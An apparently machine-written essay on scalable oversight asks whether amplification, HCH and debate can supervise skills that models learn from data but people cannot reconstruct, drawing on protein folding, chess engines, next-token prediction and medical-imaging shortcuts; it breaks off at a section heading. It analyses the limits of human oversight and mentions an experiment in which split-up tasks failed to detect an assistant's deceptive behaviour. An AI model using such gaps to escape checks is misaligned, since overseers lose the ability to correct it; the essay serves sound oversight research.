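# Learned skills that human deliberation cannot reconstruct, and whether amplification can supervise them

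## Amplification and the skills it may not reach

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to train and check AI systems on work people cannot judge unaided. Most proposals try to extend human judgment. A person works with AI helpers, or many people each take a small piece of a hard question, and their combined answer is used to train or check the model. The overseer is whoever provides this judgment, whether one person or an assisted team.

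Many capable models acquire abilities by fitting data or by self-play, without people telling them how to do the task. Such an ability is a learned competence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. The strongest self-taught chess programs learned from millions of games against themselves. People reconstruct a learned competence if they arrive at it by reasoning from what they already know, without the trained model. An overseer that consists of people reasoning may be unable to train a model to have a competence they cannot reconstruct, or to notice when a model uses it badly. This depends on why their reasoning falls short and what the overseer has to do.

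### From one person to a tree of people

The best-known version of amplification comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person who receives a question too hard to answer alone asks a copy of the current model a smaller question that would help. The person may ask several more, choosing each in light of the earlier replies, and then combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly from the original question, a step called distillation, and the process repeats with the improved model. In the first round the model's replies are noise, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. In the next round the person can use those simple answers to answer slightly harder questions. A second model learns to imitate how the person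 splits questions and combines replies, which saves a great deal of human time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes amplification as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M. If the human asks M ten subquestions each time and every round of training works perfectly, the model after seven rounds imitates a tree of 1,111,111 people.

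*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example in which a model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person can report that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person supplied the comparison, but both figures were already in the model and originally came from someone's measurements. If the figures had been missing, no better way of splitting the question would have produced them.

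If the amplification loop ran forever with perfect training, the result could be described without mentioning the model, as a person who can pass questions to a copy of that person, who can pass questions on in turn, without end. This idealised tree is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it is useful as an upper limit on what amplification can do. Christiano observes that, under some simplifying assumptions, repeated amplification converges on something very like HCH, so amplification cannot do a task that HCH cannot do.

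In debate, an opponent replaces the questioner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards each side only for winning. The paper's analogy is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out and count the score. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Its advantage over plain amplification is that no human has to think of the right subquestion, because the opponent looks for the weak spot.

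In all three, human deliberation sets the standard of correctness. When a Go program plays itself, the rules of Go determine who won, and AlphaFold's predictions could be checked against measured structures. Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification has no such external objective. A good answer is defined by how the person splits a question and recombines the answers to its parts. The distilled model need not work the way the tree does, and the researchers expect it may find heuristics that solve a problem without splitting it up. But it is still trained to match the tree's answer, so where the tree is wrong, training pulls a model that happened to be right towards the error. Debaters may use anything they have learned, but they are rewarded only for what persuades the judge.

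### Why deliberation might fall short

The plainest obstacle to amplification is missing facts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that the theory of oversight mostly treats AI's advantage over people as computational. They think it more likely that AI has learned facts about the universe that people have not. If AlphaFold seems to solve a problem that is intractable in its worst cases, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Those regularities are in measurements, and nobody had reasoned from them. Christiano gives an extreme case, a random function that exists only in one person's brain, which others can consult only by giving that person a string of digits at one per second. In a procedure that lasts N seconds, people can learn nothing about strings longer than N digits, however many brilliant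 people take part. Christiano uses the term "obstruction" for a barrier like this, which amplification cannot take any system past.

In other cases people have every fact they need but too little time. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. Anyone with a suitable procedure can check whether a single number is prime, but there are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a less obvious version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They assume for the sake of argument that amplification and debate produce honest, capable research assistants. Even then, assisted human inquiry might need far more computation than gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's weights, to reach the same knowledge. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain why a particular protein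 folds as it does would take significantly more computation than training a stronger AlphaFold. They present this as an intuition, but if correct, it would be enough to defeat an oversight scheme that has to keep pace with unsupervised systems that need less computation.

Some skills may also have no description short enough for one person to hold in mind. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, doubts that natural language can convey some kinds of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. Writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, even though readers could use their own sight to help them understand it. They would have no such help with instructions about protein folding. The text could be split among many readers, but an example from Christiano shows how demanding this would be. He imagines people who have never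 learned calculus writing a good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across the whole group, while individuals still wrote sentences that conveyed it correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that future AI research may rest on "alien heuristics", learned from patterns in vast amounts of data, that human reviewers could not follow.

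These obstacles need different remedies. One can supply data and divide the labour, but neither helps much with a skill that someone must understand as a whole before using it. A model of protein structure may well present all three obstacles at once.

### What the overseer has to do

The strictest demand on an overseer is to derive the skill by thought alone. An overseer cannot do this if the skill depends on a fact found only in data, however well it reasons.

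A more lenient demand is that the overseer learn from the examples on which the model trained. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019), which tries to define an overseer better informed than any computation up to a given size, describes such a case. Suppose a search has found axioms that predict past observations well, and a program now draws conclusions from them. People who have never seen the observations have no particular reason to believe the axioms. If HCH can see the training data, it can test the axioms against the data, come to accept them, and deduce the same conclusions in the same way.

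One can instead ask the overseer to understand the skill as it exists in the trained model, which removes the need to rediscover it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to this when it defines its goal, "amplified oversight", as feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the reasons for the system's output. This still requires reasons that one overseer can understand, or that a tree of overseers can understand in parts.

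The least demanding task is to check results, by comparing predictions with what later happens, testing the model on labelled cases it has never seen, or judging a debate. People often confuse this task with the more demanding ones. For example, no biochemist could have derived AlphaFold's skill at a desk, but that is almost no evidence about whether a laboratory can check the structures it predicts.

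### A label with 1,600 weak cues

An invented example quantifies the differences. Suppose every patient belongs to one of two equally common classes and has 1,600 measurements, or cues. The cues are independent and normally distributed, and each cue's average differs between the classes by 0.05 standard deviations. Some cues have a higher average in the first class and some in the second.

A guess based on one cue is right 51% of the time. Adding all 1,600 cues together, each with the correct sign, multiplies the separation between the class averages by the square root of the number of cues, from 0.05 to 0.05 × √1,600 = 2 standard deviations. The dividing line is then one standard deviation from each class average, which gives 84% accuracy.

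People who reason without data can know all of this and still be right only 50% of the time, because they can't tell which way any cue points. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns of directions, and the accuracy of one picked at random is typically within about one percentage point of 50%.

Labelled cases let a tree of people estimate how much each cue differs between the two classes. With *n* cases, half from each class, the estimated difference for a cue has a standard error of 2/√*n*. For a true difference of 0.05 to be three standard errors from zero, *n* must be (3 × 2 / 0.05)², or 14,400. The people would have to read 1,600 cues in each of 14,400 cases, which is about 23 million readings. At ten seconds each, that is about 7.3 years of nonstop work for one person, or 64 hours each for a thousand people. Adding up the readings would take about as many steps again. No participant needs to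 know what the label means. Classifying one new patient by hand would still take nearly four and a half hours, which is a good reason to distil the result into a model.

A model can classify patients without meeting the three-standard-error threshold that people would use to be sure of each cue. With only 400 labelled cases, the estimated direction is right for about 69% of the cues, and few of them would pass a significance test. The sum of all 1,600 cues still classifies about 65% of new patients correctly, so a skill can be real and measurable even when nearly every statement about its parts is in doubt.

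Someone who receives the finished list of directions can reproduce any verdict the model gives, but still can't explain why the 712th cue points up. Checking the model is easier than learning or understanding it. An examiner can test it on 1,000 fresh labelled patients without looking at any cues, and the score will fall within about 2.3 points of its true accuracy 95% of the time. Debate could settle a narrower dispute about a cue's average over the 14,400 cases. One debater can challenge half the data, then half of that half, and after 14 halvings the judge reads one number. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for statistical questions and note that the debaters must specify each subset in terms the judge understands.

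The example favors the tree by assuming that the cues are independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of just 0.01, once all the cues were oriented to point the right way, the best achievable accuracy would fall from 84% to about 60%. A tree that still treated them as independent would estimate its accuracy at 84%. Comparing every pair across the same 14,400 cases would take some 18 billion multiplications, or about 5,800 years at ten seconds each, although a held-out test would reveal the overconfidence in an afternoon. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain judgments that share hidden causes, and that they also assume a single human can judge each piece correctly.

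The example also supplies the list of what to read, which let the tree divide up the readings. The published experiments on amplification had similar help. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written program instead of a human to split up the problems. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, with at most 24,000 calls to that program on any task. They say that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real problems.

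Real networks do not come with a list of named cues. A network that reads photographs learns its own intermediate quantities from pixel values, and many of these may match no concept that people have a word for. Without the list, people must choose the subquestions themselves, and they can choose ones that leave out what matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. Splitting the task produced subtasks about the conversation's topic and lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

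## Contests between learned systems and people's own methods

People have tried to write down such lists of cues. For decades biochemists programmed what they knew about the forces inside a protein, and chess programmers wrote formulas for what makes a position good. These programs show how far deliberate expertise can get with years of work, plenty of data and fast computers. Learned systems eventually beat nearly all of them, though the reasons differ by case, and in chess, programmers used the handwritten formulas to help train the systems that replaced them.

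### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested how well anyone can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just measured or soon will, and keep the structures private. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements.

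According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, the early entrants either modelled each protein on relatives of known structure or worked from physical and chemical principles. Accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while the difficult proteins remained intractable. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, assembles candidate shapes from fragments of known proteins and ranks them with an energy formula that people designed. The laboratory's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* records an individual success at CASP6, in 2004, when a prediction came within 1.5 ångströms of the crystal structure, roughly the width of a carbon atom.

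The first AlphaFold entered in 2018 and won with a summed score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. These sums measure how far an entry stands above the rest of the field. In 2020 the redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0, and Baker's group came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Errors in distance are easier to interpret. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

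AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from mutations that tend to occur together, which biologists already knew were a clue to a protein's shape. If two amino acids press against each other in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may ruin the fit unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Surviving species therefore tend to carry both changes or neither. If someone lines up the same protein from thousands of species, one per row, two columns that change together suggest that those positions touch, even if they are far apart on the chain.

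The program begins by collecting and aligning related sequences in this way. Its network keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of positions. In each of 48 successive blocks, it multiplies columns of the alignment table together, sums over the sequences, and uses the result to revise the pair table, which then guides its next pass over the alignment. Distances in a real object must also be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C, so the network revises each pair's entry using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. A last module places the amino acids in space as loose pieces, at first ignoring that the chain must hold together, and the whole network runs again on its own output.

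People designed this machinery, and Jumper and colleagues note that earlier methods had also used correlated mutations. But nobody could write down how much each weak correlation should count in combination with all the others. Training on measured structures set those weights. The hand-designed methods therefore illustrate two of the obstacles to deliberation. They lacked facts present only in data, and the finished skill has no description short enough for one person to hold in mind.

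#### What the learned system saved

Chemists could in principle compute a protein's structure from physics, without any training structures, because they broadly understand the forces that make it fold. The only obstacle seems to be computing time. A standard simulation advances about two femtoseconds per step, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs some 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces on every atom of the protein and the water around it. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of twelve small, fast-folding proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the overall arrangement of a chain of 2,180 amino acids.

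It could do so because it skips the folding process and predicts the end state directly. This saved computing time and avoided two other difficulties that Jumper and colleagues list for the physical approach: a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and people struggle to write sufficiently accurate models of the forces. If the model is slightly wrong, even a faster computer can arrive at the wrong shape.

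The saving depended on work that laboratories had already done. By 2021 they had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months to years. At six months apiece, that comes to 50,000 years of work. AlphaFold learned from these structures to predict those of proteins that nobody had measured.

#### The contests since 2020

After AlphaFold 2's code became public, the five best automatic entries in 2022 were all modified versions of it, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that entrants at CASP16, in 2024, missed no target's overall fold, and that groups using some version of AlphaFold did better than groups using none.

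The usual measure of accuracy, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of a protein's amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the median of the best scores for single proteins has exceeded 90 since 2020 and barely changed between 2022 and 2024. They attribute this plateau mainly to uncertainty in the experiments. For three targets, an assessor used the comparison with predictions to suggest corrections to the measured structure. They also note that methods with human input beat fully automatic ones for much of CASP's history. In 2024, however, the most accurate single entry was automatic.

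The remaining failures suggest that prediction methods may rely on what evolution has preserved rather than on computing the forces correctly. Accuracy tends to fall when a protein has few known relatives, although Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without any. One CASP16 target was a fragment of a viral protein, cut at a place where nature does not cut it. In the experiment, its loose end folded back and joined a sheet, while most predictions left it sticking out as a helix. A method that computed the forces correctly would have no special trouble with an unnatural cut.

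Across 42 RNA targets at CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best learned methods predicted structures no better than traditional methods did, and that both did very poorly without a related structure to copy. The researchers think the most likely reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If so, learned systems beat human methods on proteins largely because they had more data to learn from, and they lose that advantage where few structures have been measured.

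CASP (2026) focused its latest round on such weak spots, including RNA, antibodies bound to their targets, and proteins with little evolutionary information. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among the structures they produce. Selection had been a persistent weakness in 2024, when Yuan and colleagues found that most groups ranked their own models poorly.

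#### A rematch with general reasoners

Testing coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, comes closer to testing general reasoning on this problem. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave 12 agents CASP16 targets under fixed time limits and forbade them to use other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the GDT_TS scale when it could consult databases of known sequences and structures. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, not far above the score of about 20 for a random shape. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 where they could copy the structure of a close relative, and scored less than half as well where a search found none.

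Zheng concludes that people have underestimated these agents, and 56.9 is a striking score for a general-purpose system. The drop from 56.9 to 24.1 is even more informative here, because the reasoner was the same and only lacked the facts. Physical knowledge did not make up for the missing facts. When an agent had made two attempts at a structure, Rosetta's energy formula and a traditional force field were barely better than chance at picking the more accurate one. This counts against the hope that hand-written physics could check predictions it was too slow to produce.

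Even the agents' partial success may not have come from deliberation. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) asked models to continue the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins. The latest Claude models could predict the next amino acid, including in 56 proteins first published after their training data ended, but failed when Tu shuffled the protein. Other companies' models showed no sign of the skill. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that models of this kind recall structures rather than work them out. Tu's result on new proteins suggests something more general than memorised sequences, though it concerns sequences, not structures. In either case, the model uses a learned skill, so its score doesn't show what a group of people could achieve by reasoning.

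### Chess

The rules of chess fit on a page, and anyone with unlimited time to calculate could work out the value of every position from them alone. Players have limited time, so people's first solution was to combine a fast search with a written summary of chess knowledge.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and early versions of Stockfish, a free program that became the strongest of its type, both worked this way. Their programmers wrote an evaluation function, a formula that gives points for material, king safety, pawn structure and so on. The programs looked many moves ahead, applied the formula to the positions they reached, and discarded lines that could not change their choice of move. The method produced superhuman play, but *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that the combined chess mastery of the formula's designers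 became the limiting factor.

That history should encourage anyone who believes in amplification, because a fixed procedure that applied modest human judgments millions of times and combined the results beat every human player, including those whose knowledge went into the formula.

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess. Its network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an expected result. AlphaZero plays against itself, using a search guided by these outputs to choose moves, and the network then trains to match the search's choices and the results of the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its better evaluation of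 each position made up for the difference.

The match tested more than written against learned judgment, because the two programs also searched differently and ran on different hardware. Critics objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind addressed much of this criticism with a longer match, published in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

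Stockfish's own development better isolates the effect of evaluation. In 2020 its developers kept the traditional search and added a small neural network to judge positions. They announced that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. In 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation formula altogether but still kept the search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a standard rating list from April 2026 that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design, at 3444. With that gap, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77% against Leela. People had the rules and an enormous amount of computing time, but they could not express what makes a position good in a formula that a team could write and maintain.

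The first networks in Stockfish were trained on evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching to a moderate depth with its handwritten formula. Stockfish then played much better with the networks than it had with the formula. This process is very close to amplification followed by distillation. But the developers could also play thousands of test games and keep only the changes that won, an outside check that amplification lacks.

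Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took distillation further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first circulated as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions and legal moves from 10 million games, then trained a 270-million-parameter network on the resulting 15 billion data points. The network chooses a move without looking ahead in the usual sense, and it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess.

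*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that "grandmaster" overstates the network's strength, since it rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. Ratings depend on the opponents, and engines that search are well placed to exploit the tactical mistakes of one that doesn't. Ruoss and colleagues found that their network could not copy Stockfish perfectly. Much of what a long calculation finds can be compressed into a quick judgment, but some of it is lost, and nobody can work out what the network retained by reading its 270 million parameters.

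#### Strange moves without learning

Endgame tablebases also produce moves that no player can explain, although they involve no learning. A tablebase lists every position with a few pieces left on the board. The program that builds it starts from the checkmates, marks every position from which a player can force one in a single move, and works backwards until it has labelled every position. The complete tables for seven pieces cover about 423 trillion positions, and the longest forced mate in them takes 549 moves.

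Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built some of the first chess endgame tables. Players considered queen against rook a routine win, and in the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against Thompson's table within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed against defensive moves from the table that no human would have played. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. In 1983 Thompson's calculations showed that two bishops generally beat a lone knight, an ending most authorities had considered drawn since the nineteenth century.

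An overseer can check a tablebase's move far more easily than AlphaZero's, though the two may look equally mysterious to a spectator. If the table gives White a forced mate in 40, there must be a White move after which every Black reply leaves a mate in 39 or fewer. Anyone can check this by comparing the entry with a few dozen neighbouring ones. If the entry is wrong, one of those neighbours is wrong too, and a challenger can follow the error move by move to a supposed checkmate that isn't one. That takes at most 40 steps, although building the table took trillions. Only lack of time stops people from working out the tablebase's answers themselves, and those answers suit debate very well. AlphaZero's estimate that White will probably win does not rest on a similar chain of exact claims.

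### The next word and the next result

Language models first train on predicting text, and people practise something like it whenever they read. In the best-known contest, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess each next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of web text before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, taking roughly 36 seconds per guess, and ended with between 26% and 32% right.

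Some of the gap arose because the players had not studied how the models split words into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They warn that this filter also removes many rare names, which favour a model with wide knowledge.

A second experiment tested how well people could estimate the probability of each possible next token. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time and stated how likely each was to be the true continuation. The researchers used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is choosing between. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

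The participants probably lost mostly because they lacked facts that the models had stored. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may store more general knowledge than people do, which would make the result a poor guide to other abilities such as planning. The participants also worked alone and from memory, so their defeat is weak evidence about what an assisted overseer with access to the training text could do.

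#### Predicting experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* introduced BrainBench, which tests the ability to forecast experimental results. Each question shows two versions of the abstract of a recent neuroscience article, the original and one altered to report a substantially different result while remaining coherent. The models averaged about 81% correct and the human experts about 63%. The researchers counted whichever abstract a model predicted better, word by word, as its choice, so the models did not argue their way to an answer. The test therefore measured next-word prediction again, applied to how methods and findings go together in a scientific field, even though forecasting an experiment looks more like expert deliberation.

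*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 BrainBench cases written by GPT-4 and answers from 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists were clearly less accurate than the models, but combining a person's answer with a model's, weighted by how confident each was, improved on the model alone. People and models found different cases hard, so the neuroscientists were sometimes right where the models were wrong.

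In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked human experts and language models which of two AI research ideas had worked better on a set of benchmarks. On language-processing ideas, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model that the researchers had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper-retrieval tool was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions and 77% on the full test set. Leading models of the time without that training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even with the same retrieval tool.

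Practice on thousands of past outcomes thus helped where general intelligence and a library were not enough for either people or models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on recorded results matched or beat frontier models at the same kind of forecast. Its data cover only language processing and come from a public archive of benchmark scores, which may contain errors.

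*Language Models as AI Research World Models*, from October 2026, separates knowledge from thinking more directly. It tested how well language models predict the results of AI experiments, using more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. The recorded experiments had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the real outcomes by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. Across 13 language models, adding this knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or making the same one reason for longer.

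This is a mild form of the missing-facts obstacle, because people could read the records too. At ten minutes each, 2,600 records would take one person about 430 hours, or a team of fifty little more than a working day. They might not draw the same lessons, but they would no longer be guessing without the evidence.

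## Medical images: real signs and shortcuts that clinicians do not see

An ophthalmologist looking at a photograph of an eye may be unable to answer a question that a neural network answers well from the same photograph. Some of these networks have picked up real features of the body that nobody had noticed. Others rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people meant the model to detect, such as the way one hospital marks its X-rays. Both kinds of network can score highly, so an overseer needs more than the score to tell them apart.

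### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Doctors photograph the back of the eye to look for disease. The photographs show the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that gives sharp central vision). Ophthalmologists did not know that these photographs also reveal the patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

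AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. For a model that predicts sex, it is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of positive cases the model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags as the threshold for a positive verdict loosens, so the area does not depend on any one threshold. In the invented example of 1,600 weak cues, the best model is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the scores for each sex follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% correct.

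Yamashita and colleagues tried the same task with hand-chosen features that ophthalmologists already knew how to describe, including the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. They combined the measurements using logistic regression, which gives each one a weight and adds up the results. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults, which corresponds to about 71% correct. The two teams studied different populations, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is only a rough measure of what the chosen features missed.

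Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's 0.97. Poplin's test patients were new to the network, but they came from the same two sources as the training patients. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, had clinicians build a model without writing any code. They trained it on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it reached 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% when they tested it on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital.

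Almost all of that fall came from diseased eyes. The model was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. Korot and colleagues take this as a hint that the model uses the fovea, though a disease that damages the fovea may also degrade the rest of the image. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached only 0.80 with 135,667 images from a mixed population of hospital patients. The skill evidently transfers to another hospital, but 0.97 is a poor guide to how well it works on diseased eyes.

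Researchers have been slower to find out what the networks detect. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, trained a network on 4,746 photographs and used maps of the regions that influenced it to guess what it was detecting. They screened these guesses on 100 new photographs and tested those that passed on 400 more. They criticize Yamashita's study for testing about 40 features on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, a problem their two-stage design addresses. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 40 features would pass by chance.

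Five differences survived. Men had a slightly darker area around the optic disc, and their vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and covered more of one quadrant. The largest of these differences was 0.3 standard deviations, enough to guess a patient's sex correctly 56% of the time. All five together would give an AUROC of about 0.65 if they were independent, but they can't be, because four of them describe the same vessels. So some of the signs are real and people can now name them, but they account for only a small part of what the network can do.

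### Race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race as Asian, Black or White (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The networks' AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Radiologists perform at chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. The result is stranger than the one for sex because self-reported race is a social category only loosely connected to ancestry.

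Known differences between the groups explained little of it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density hardly affected the networks' performance.

The team then damaged the images in various ways:

- They shrank them. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 pixels a side, and the predictions still beat chance at 4 by 4 pixels.
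- They added noise, which left an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, or blur, which left 0.64 to 0.72.
- They filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The networks still did well on pictures that the team's own radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.
- They covered the regions that had most influenced the network, which left at least 0.67, or cut the image into nine and used one piece, which usually worked almost as well as the whole.

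The signal is therefore spread thinly over the whole image and every scale of detail. It resembles the 1,600 weak cues, except that here nobody has listed the cues. An overseer who asked where in the image the network found the patient's race would get no useful answer.

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that local imaging habits were responsible, because in two of their datasets every patient had passed through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports Lotter's 2024 finding that technical settings such as the view contribute a great deal. In one standard view the beam passes through the patient from back to front, and in another from front to back, which is common when the patient is too ill to leave bed. If one group has more bedside X-rays than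 another, the view reveals something about race even if anatomy does not differ. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Burns and colleagues that predicted race from only a count of the pixels at each level of grey. Such a count contains no shapes, though it could reflect body tissue as well as the exposure of the film.

#### Whether diagnostic models use it

Gichoya and colleagues also argued that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race, and therefore produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments did not test this, and later work gives reasons for doubt. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and measured how well a small added classifier could extract race from its internal features. The AUROC was only 0.64 for sorting patients into four groups. A mammography study, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic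 density prediction across imaging techniques*, similarly found that a network trained to predict race reached 0.95, while versions built on networks trained to measure breast density reached about 0.8. Even these lower figures show only that information about race is available inside the network. They do not measure whether the diagnosis depends on it.

Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs modestly reduced the recoverable race signal on images from a second hospital, from 0.62 to 0.59, but did not eliminate it. There was almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Cropping made no difference on images from the original hospital.

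An AUROC can also hide unequal treatment. If a model gives every patient in one group a slightly higher score, the ranking within that group stays the same, but more of its healthy members score above the threshold for a positive result. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a study of 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model ranked patients significantly worse in one race group than in another. Yet in one of the hospitals, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between race groups, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays that did not show the disease. The pattern persisted in classifiers built on a network with random, untrained weights, which suggests that it does not come from anything the networks had learned about race beforehand. Differences between the groups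 in age, illness or X-ray view could also produce it.

### How researchers exposed three shortcuts

#### Pneumonia and the hospital

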